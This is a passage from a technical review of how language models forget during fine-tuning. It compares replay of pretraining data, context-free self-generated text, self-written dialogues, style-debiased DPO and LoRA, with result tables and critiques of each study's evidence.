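At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient on the replayed old text, g(old), is small because the model already predicts that text about as well as it can. As the model moves away from that point, g(old) grows and pulls it back. This happens whether a shared style, new facts or a high learning rate moved the model, so replay's success doesn't show what caused the forgetting.

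*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* measured how much old text a model needs. The researchers fine-tuned five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on twelve kinds of text, such as emails, code and scientific papers. Across 1,500 runs, this formula predicted the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

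L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the amount of new text, and N is the number of parameters. The researchers fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text. In this formula, replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + Bp times as large.

For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74. With 1% pretraining text, the model forgets as if it were 6.4 times as large, and the middle term shrinks to about a quarter. By the same calculation, it shrinks to about half for Wikipedia articles and to less than a twentieth for mathematics exercises. The exercises come from templates, so replay helped most with the most uniform format. But the exercises also differ greatly from the pretraining text, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these two properties.

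In one run of the smallest model, replay at 1% had used only about 600,000 tokens of old text by the time the model reached its best score on the new text. Replay hardly changed that score, although the model took longer to reach it. When the researchers limited the supply of old text and repeated it many times, the model began to memorize it, which weakened the protection. Replay also requires access to the pretraining data, which many model makers don't release.

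The formula predicts average loss over all pretraining text, not factual recall. If a model forgets a few thousand rare facts, its average loss may hardly change, because few tokens depend on those facts.

Lin and colleagues give some evidence on recall. When they expanded their training set towards the whole of Wikipedia, they raised the learning rate by a factor of 30, which lowered the model's score on Natural Questions. They then increased the share of pretraining text and of study texts about other Wikipedia articles, in equal amounts, and the score recovered. Because the answers to Natural Questions are in Wikipedia, the study texts could have retaught the facts, so the recovery doesn't show what pretraining text does by itself.

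Recall of the original target documents also fell and then recovered, although the number of training steps on those documents stayed at 5,000. At the low point, the model still gave well-formed answers. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, for example, it named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won in another year. This looks more like interference between similar facts than a problem with style or format. Lin and colleagues leave open why pretraining text also helps a model learn new facts.

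### Replaying the student's own text

A developer without the original data can have the student write the replay text before fine-tuning begins. Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, derive this method from the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the tuned model π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(x) log π₀(x) − Σ π₀(x) log π(x)

Here x ranges over all possible texts. The first sum doesn't depend on the tuned model. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary training loss on text that the original model writes. Training on such text therefore limits how far the tuned model moves from the original. The samples should represent everything the original model might write, so Bansal and Sanghavi prompt it with only the token that marks the beginning of a text.

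OLMo-1B was fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The middle column below is the average over common-sense questions, MMLU and two sets of reasoning and exam questions.

| Training | Earlier tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 1.6% |
| Mathematics only | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Mathematics and pretraining text | 24.7% | 15.1% |
| Mathematics and the model's own answers to the same problems | 25.1% | 19.7% |
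| Mathematics and context-free text | 28.2% | 29.3% |
| Mathematics only, with LoRA | 28.2% | 20.2% |

Context-free text preserved most of the earlier scores with almost no loss in mathematics. That row shows the results with half as many synthetic texts as mathematics examples, the best amount the researchers found. With equal numbers, the scores were 27.4% and 26.0%, and with a tenth as many synthetic texts they were 27.6% and 28.4%. Using the model's own answers to the mathematics problems worked badly because the untuned model got nearly all of them wrong, so training gave it both a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

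Pretraining text raised OLMo's common-sense score from 40.9% to 46.7%, but its score on the hard reasoning tasks stayed near 11%, compared with 25.6% before tuning. In the scaling study, by contrast, 1% pretraining text was enough to limit forgetting. That study measured how well models predicted web pages, while the OLMo study measured how well they answered test questions, and replay that preserves the first ability may not preserve the second.

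This experiment doesn't measure factual knowledge either, because OLMo-1B scored 24.4% on MMLU before tuning, about what guessing would give. It scored between 23% and 24.2% afterwards with every method. The recovery came from the common-sense and reasoning tasks.

Bansal and Sanghavi also trained an 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 on medical reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 45.0% to 35.8% with ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 51.7% with context-free text. The word "Wait" appeared 4.9 times per medical answer before tuning, 2.4 times after ordinary tuning and 4.2 times with context-free text. Replaying this text seems to have preserved a habit of checking. It helped much less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that depend more on knowledge, where the score fell from 49.0% to 43.4% with ordinary tuning and to 44.4% with context-free text.

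In *Talking to Yourself*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used short dialogues that the student model wrote before fine-tuning, making up questions and answering them. They mixed 10,000 of these dialogues with 10,000 examples of five tasks, including summarization and translation. The table shows each score before tuning, after full fine-tuning on the tasks alone, and after tuning on the mixture.

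| Student | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.8 → 58.4 → 59.3 | 64.7 → 59.7 → 65.5 | 67.6 → 46.1 → 63.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 47.2 → 46.7 → 47.9 | 23.0 → 10.9 → 21.3 | 44.6 → 0.7 → 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 → 73.8 → 74.4 | 82.0 → 74.6 → 82.5 | 74.1 → 53.9 → 68.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.6 → 62.9 → 64.7 | 75.8 → 51.5 → 68.2 | 61.1 → 38.0 → 63.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.6 → 53.4 → 53.7 | 35.7 → 23.3 → 35.1 | 46.0 → 2.2 → 24.8 |

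The self-dialogues restored much of the lost ability in mathematics and instruction following. Fine-tuning had lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points in every model, so there was little lost knowledge for the method to restore.

### Whether the replay text has to be familiar

Self-dialogues add a second source of text to the dataset, so they make it more varied as well as more familiar to the model. To see which property mattered, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B using LoRA, replacing the self-dialogues with the same number of dialogues by other models.

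| Author of the dialogues | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No dialogues | 65.6% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, the student | 74.2% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.8% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 56.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.3% | 60.3% |

Adding dialogues written by any of the other models left MMLU scores 1.6 to 4.4 points lower than adding none. If variety were the remedy, these dialogues should have helped. The result supports the explanation that unfamiliar answers cause the damage.

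Results with UltraChat, a public set of dialogues by ChatGPT, complicate that conclusion. With UltraChat in the mixture, the same student scored 70.1% on GSM8K and 65.3% on MMLU, so another model's dialogues preserved the MMLU score as well as the student's own did. The models that wrote the dialogues in the table also differed in ability, and the two Llama-2 models used a different prompt, about everyday life. Unfamiliar text can evidently do harm, but that seems to depend on its content.

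The protection didn't depend on dialogues about mathematics. Only about 5% of the dialogues by Llama-3-8B involved mathematics, logic or code, and removing them changed its GSM8K score from 74.2% to 73.7%. Mixing in real GSM8K training problems, whose solutions were not in the student's own words, worked less well than the dialogues. The student's score fell sharply at first, then slowly recovered, but was still below the original after 240 steps.

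Sun and colleagues conclude that much of the forgetting comes from "style-induced" drift in the weights. Their evidence fits a wider explanation just as well, because a model's own dialogues preserve its reasoning habits and how it handles instructions, as well as its style.

Their mathematical argument also has a gap. They split the gradient from the task data into a style part and a content part, and assume that self-written text has almost no gradient in the style directions. If self-written text makes up a fraction ε of the mixture, averaging multiplies the task's style part by 1 − ε. It multiplies the task's content part by 1 − ε as well, although they state that the content part is preserved, so the ratio of style to content in the task's gradient stays the same.

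A model's own unfiltered samples produce no gradient on average at the start of training, because the model already gives them the right probabilities. Once the model has drifted, training on them pulls it back towards its original behaviour. This effect is the KL penalty that Bansal and Sanghavi derive, and it resists changes in both style and content.

Self-written replay takes some computing time, and too much of it interferes with learning the new tasks. In tests with Llama-3-8B, performance on those tasks dropped sharply with more than 1.25 replay dialogues per task example. A weak model may also write repetitive or false text and then train on it. Training on fresh answers to the new task, which limited forgetting in experiments described earlier, uses familiar text as the task examples themselves instead of adding it alongside them.

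### Cancelling the style gradient

*Style-Debiased DPO* describes the most direct attempt to remove style from the training signal. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The researchers first taught a model new facts with synthetic text, then paired reference answers, as the chosen ones, with the model's own answers, as the rejected ones.

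This recipe fails if the model already knows many of the facts. In one dataset, about two thirds of the rejected answers were correct, and in another, 85% were. These answers differed from the reference only in length, wording or format, so ordinary DPO taught the model to avoid correct statements because of how it had phrased them.

The proposed method has a judge model find such pairs and reverses them, so that training favours the model's own correct answer. Suppose a fraction p of the pairs contain a real factual error. Each reversed pair then receives the weight

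w = p / (1 − p)

With five pairs, two of which contain an error, w is 2/3. If the style gradient is equally large in every pair before weighting, the two ordinary pairs contribute 2 towards the reference style and the three reversed pairs contribute −3 × 2/3 = −2. The style gradients cancel, leaving only the difference in facts.

The cancellation works only if the style difference is the same in every pair, and the proof covers only the average gradient at the start of training. SFT has no rejected answers to reverse, so a developer can't apply the method directly to an ordinary set of teacher answers.

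One test used facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. The model had learned both current and earlier facts from the synthetic text, and had to give one or the other depending on the date in the question.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Current facts | Earlier facts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text only | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| Then ordinary DPO | 62.0% | 85.5% |
| Then style-debiased DPO | 98.7% | 97.6% |

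Ordinary DPO lowered the model's score on current facts by 27 points, although only 15% of its pairs contained a factual error. This is strong evidence that a training signal mostly about style can damage factual answers. But DPO does this by directly lowering the probability of correct answers, including the words that state the fact. SFT on correct answers never does that, so the result doesn't show that uniform teacher answers would cause a similar loss. The facts were also newly learned, and the test used only one random seed.

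In a second test, on questions about 265 stories and articles, the model scored 56.2% after training on synthetic text. Style-debiased DPO raised this to an average of 58.6% over three runs. Ordinary DPO gained almost nothing, even after the researchers removed many of the pairs whose rejected answer was correct. A method that corrects only for length gained 1.1 points. Cancelling the style gradient may therefore have helped, but reversing the pairs also gives the model extra practice on its own correct answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

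The paper's direct test of the reversal is weaker than its best score suggests. At the same learning rate, runs scored 56.6% with reversed pairs and 55.8% without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. The best single run scored 59.2% with reversed pairs, but it used a different learning rate from the run without them.

General abilities changed little in the preference stage. The average over six benchmarks, including MMLU, fell by 7.1 points over the whole procedure, and 6.3 of those points came from the synthetic text. Half of the preference data consisted of general pairs that the researchers had added to prevent forgetting, so the small change in this stage can't be attributed to the cancellation alone.

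### LoRA as a safeguard

LoRA restricts how the weights can change without altering the training data. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues found that, in training on mathematics and code, LoRA preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did. LoRA also learned less of the new material, which alone could have explained the reduced forgetting.

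In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared forgetting in models that had reached about the same accuracy with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small older language model, on six classification tasks. LoRA usually caused less forgetting of the pretraining text, but at high learning rates it caused more than full fine-tuning did.

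To find out why, Shuttleworth and colleagues split each weight matrix into separate directions, ranked by strength, and compared them before and after training. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing strong directions, while LoRA added new ones, which the researchers call "intruder dimensions", that resembled none of the originals. In RoBERTa, the number of intruder dimensions rose with forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

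The study then weakened the intruder directions after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder direction in each matrix to 30% of its strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting instead. Much of the forgetting therefore came from a few directions that contributed little to the new task. The study did not vary the style of the data, so it doesn't show whether a shared style produces such directions.

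Intruder dimensions also accumulate. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task, its performance on the earlier tasks fell more than it did with full fine-tuning.

Newer results are also mixed. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on the five tasks alone, LoRA preserved more of the GSM8K score than full fine-tuning in four of five models, but the two methods differed by less than 2 points on MMLU. OLMo-1B kept more of its earlier scores with LoRA but learned much less mathematics. In Bansal and Sanghavi's medical experiment, LoRA gave lower scores than full fine-tuning on three of the four earlier tests and slightly smaller gains in medicine.

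In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, LoRA mostly changed stylistic words, yet it led to more accurate answers than full fine-tuning. This suggests that changes beyond style do more harm than learning a teacher's style, but the evidence is weak because both methods used the same learning rate.

### The remedies compared

None of the remedies in this table varied the style of fine-tuning answers on its own and then tested old facts.

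| Remedy | Held fixed | What improved | Cost | Cause it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four teachers instead of one | Questions and student | Breadth and vocabulary of the output | Less familiar answers, with mixed effects on safety | None, since recall was not part of the test |
| Five wordings of each biography | Facts | Answers about new facts, from 9.7% to over 96.6% | More text to write | A single wording makes new facts hard to use |
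| Varied study strategies | Source documents and amount of synthetic text | Recall of new facts, from 16% to 66% | About 4 billion words of synthetic text | Too little variety in content and treatment, more than in wording |
| 1% pretraining text | New text and student | Loss on old text | Access to the original data | General drift, whatever its source |
| Context-free text by the student | New task and number of training steps | Common sense and reasoning | Time to generate text | Distance from the original model |
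| Dialogues by the student | Task examples | Mathematics and instruction following, with little change in MMLU | Twice as many training examples | Unfamiliar answers, though UltraChat is an exception |
| Style-debiased DPO | Questions and both answers in each pair | Recall of newly taught facts | A judge model and careful limits on training | Style, when training penalizes correct answers |
| LoRA | Training data | Earlier abilities, in most single-task tests | Often less learning, and more forgetting over several tasks | Large changes along a few new directions in the weights |
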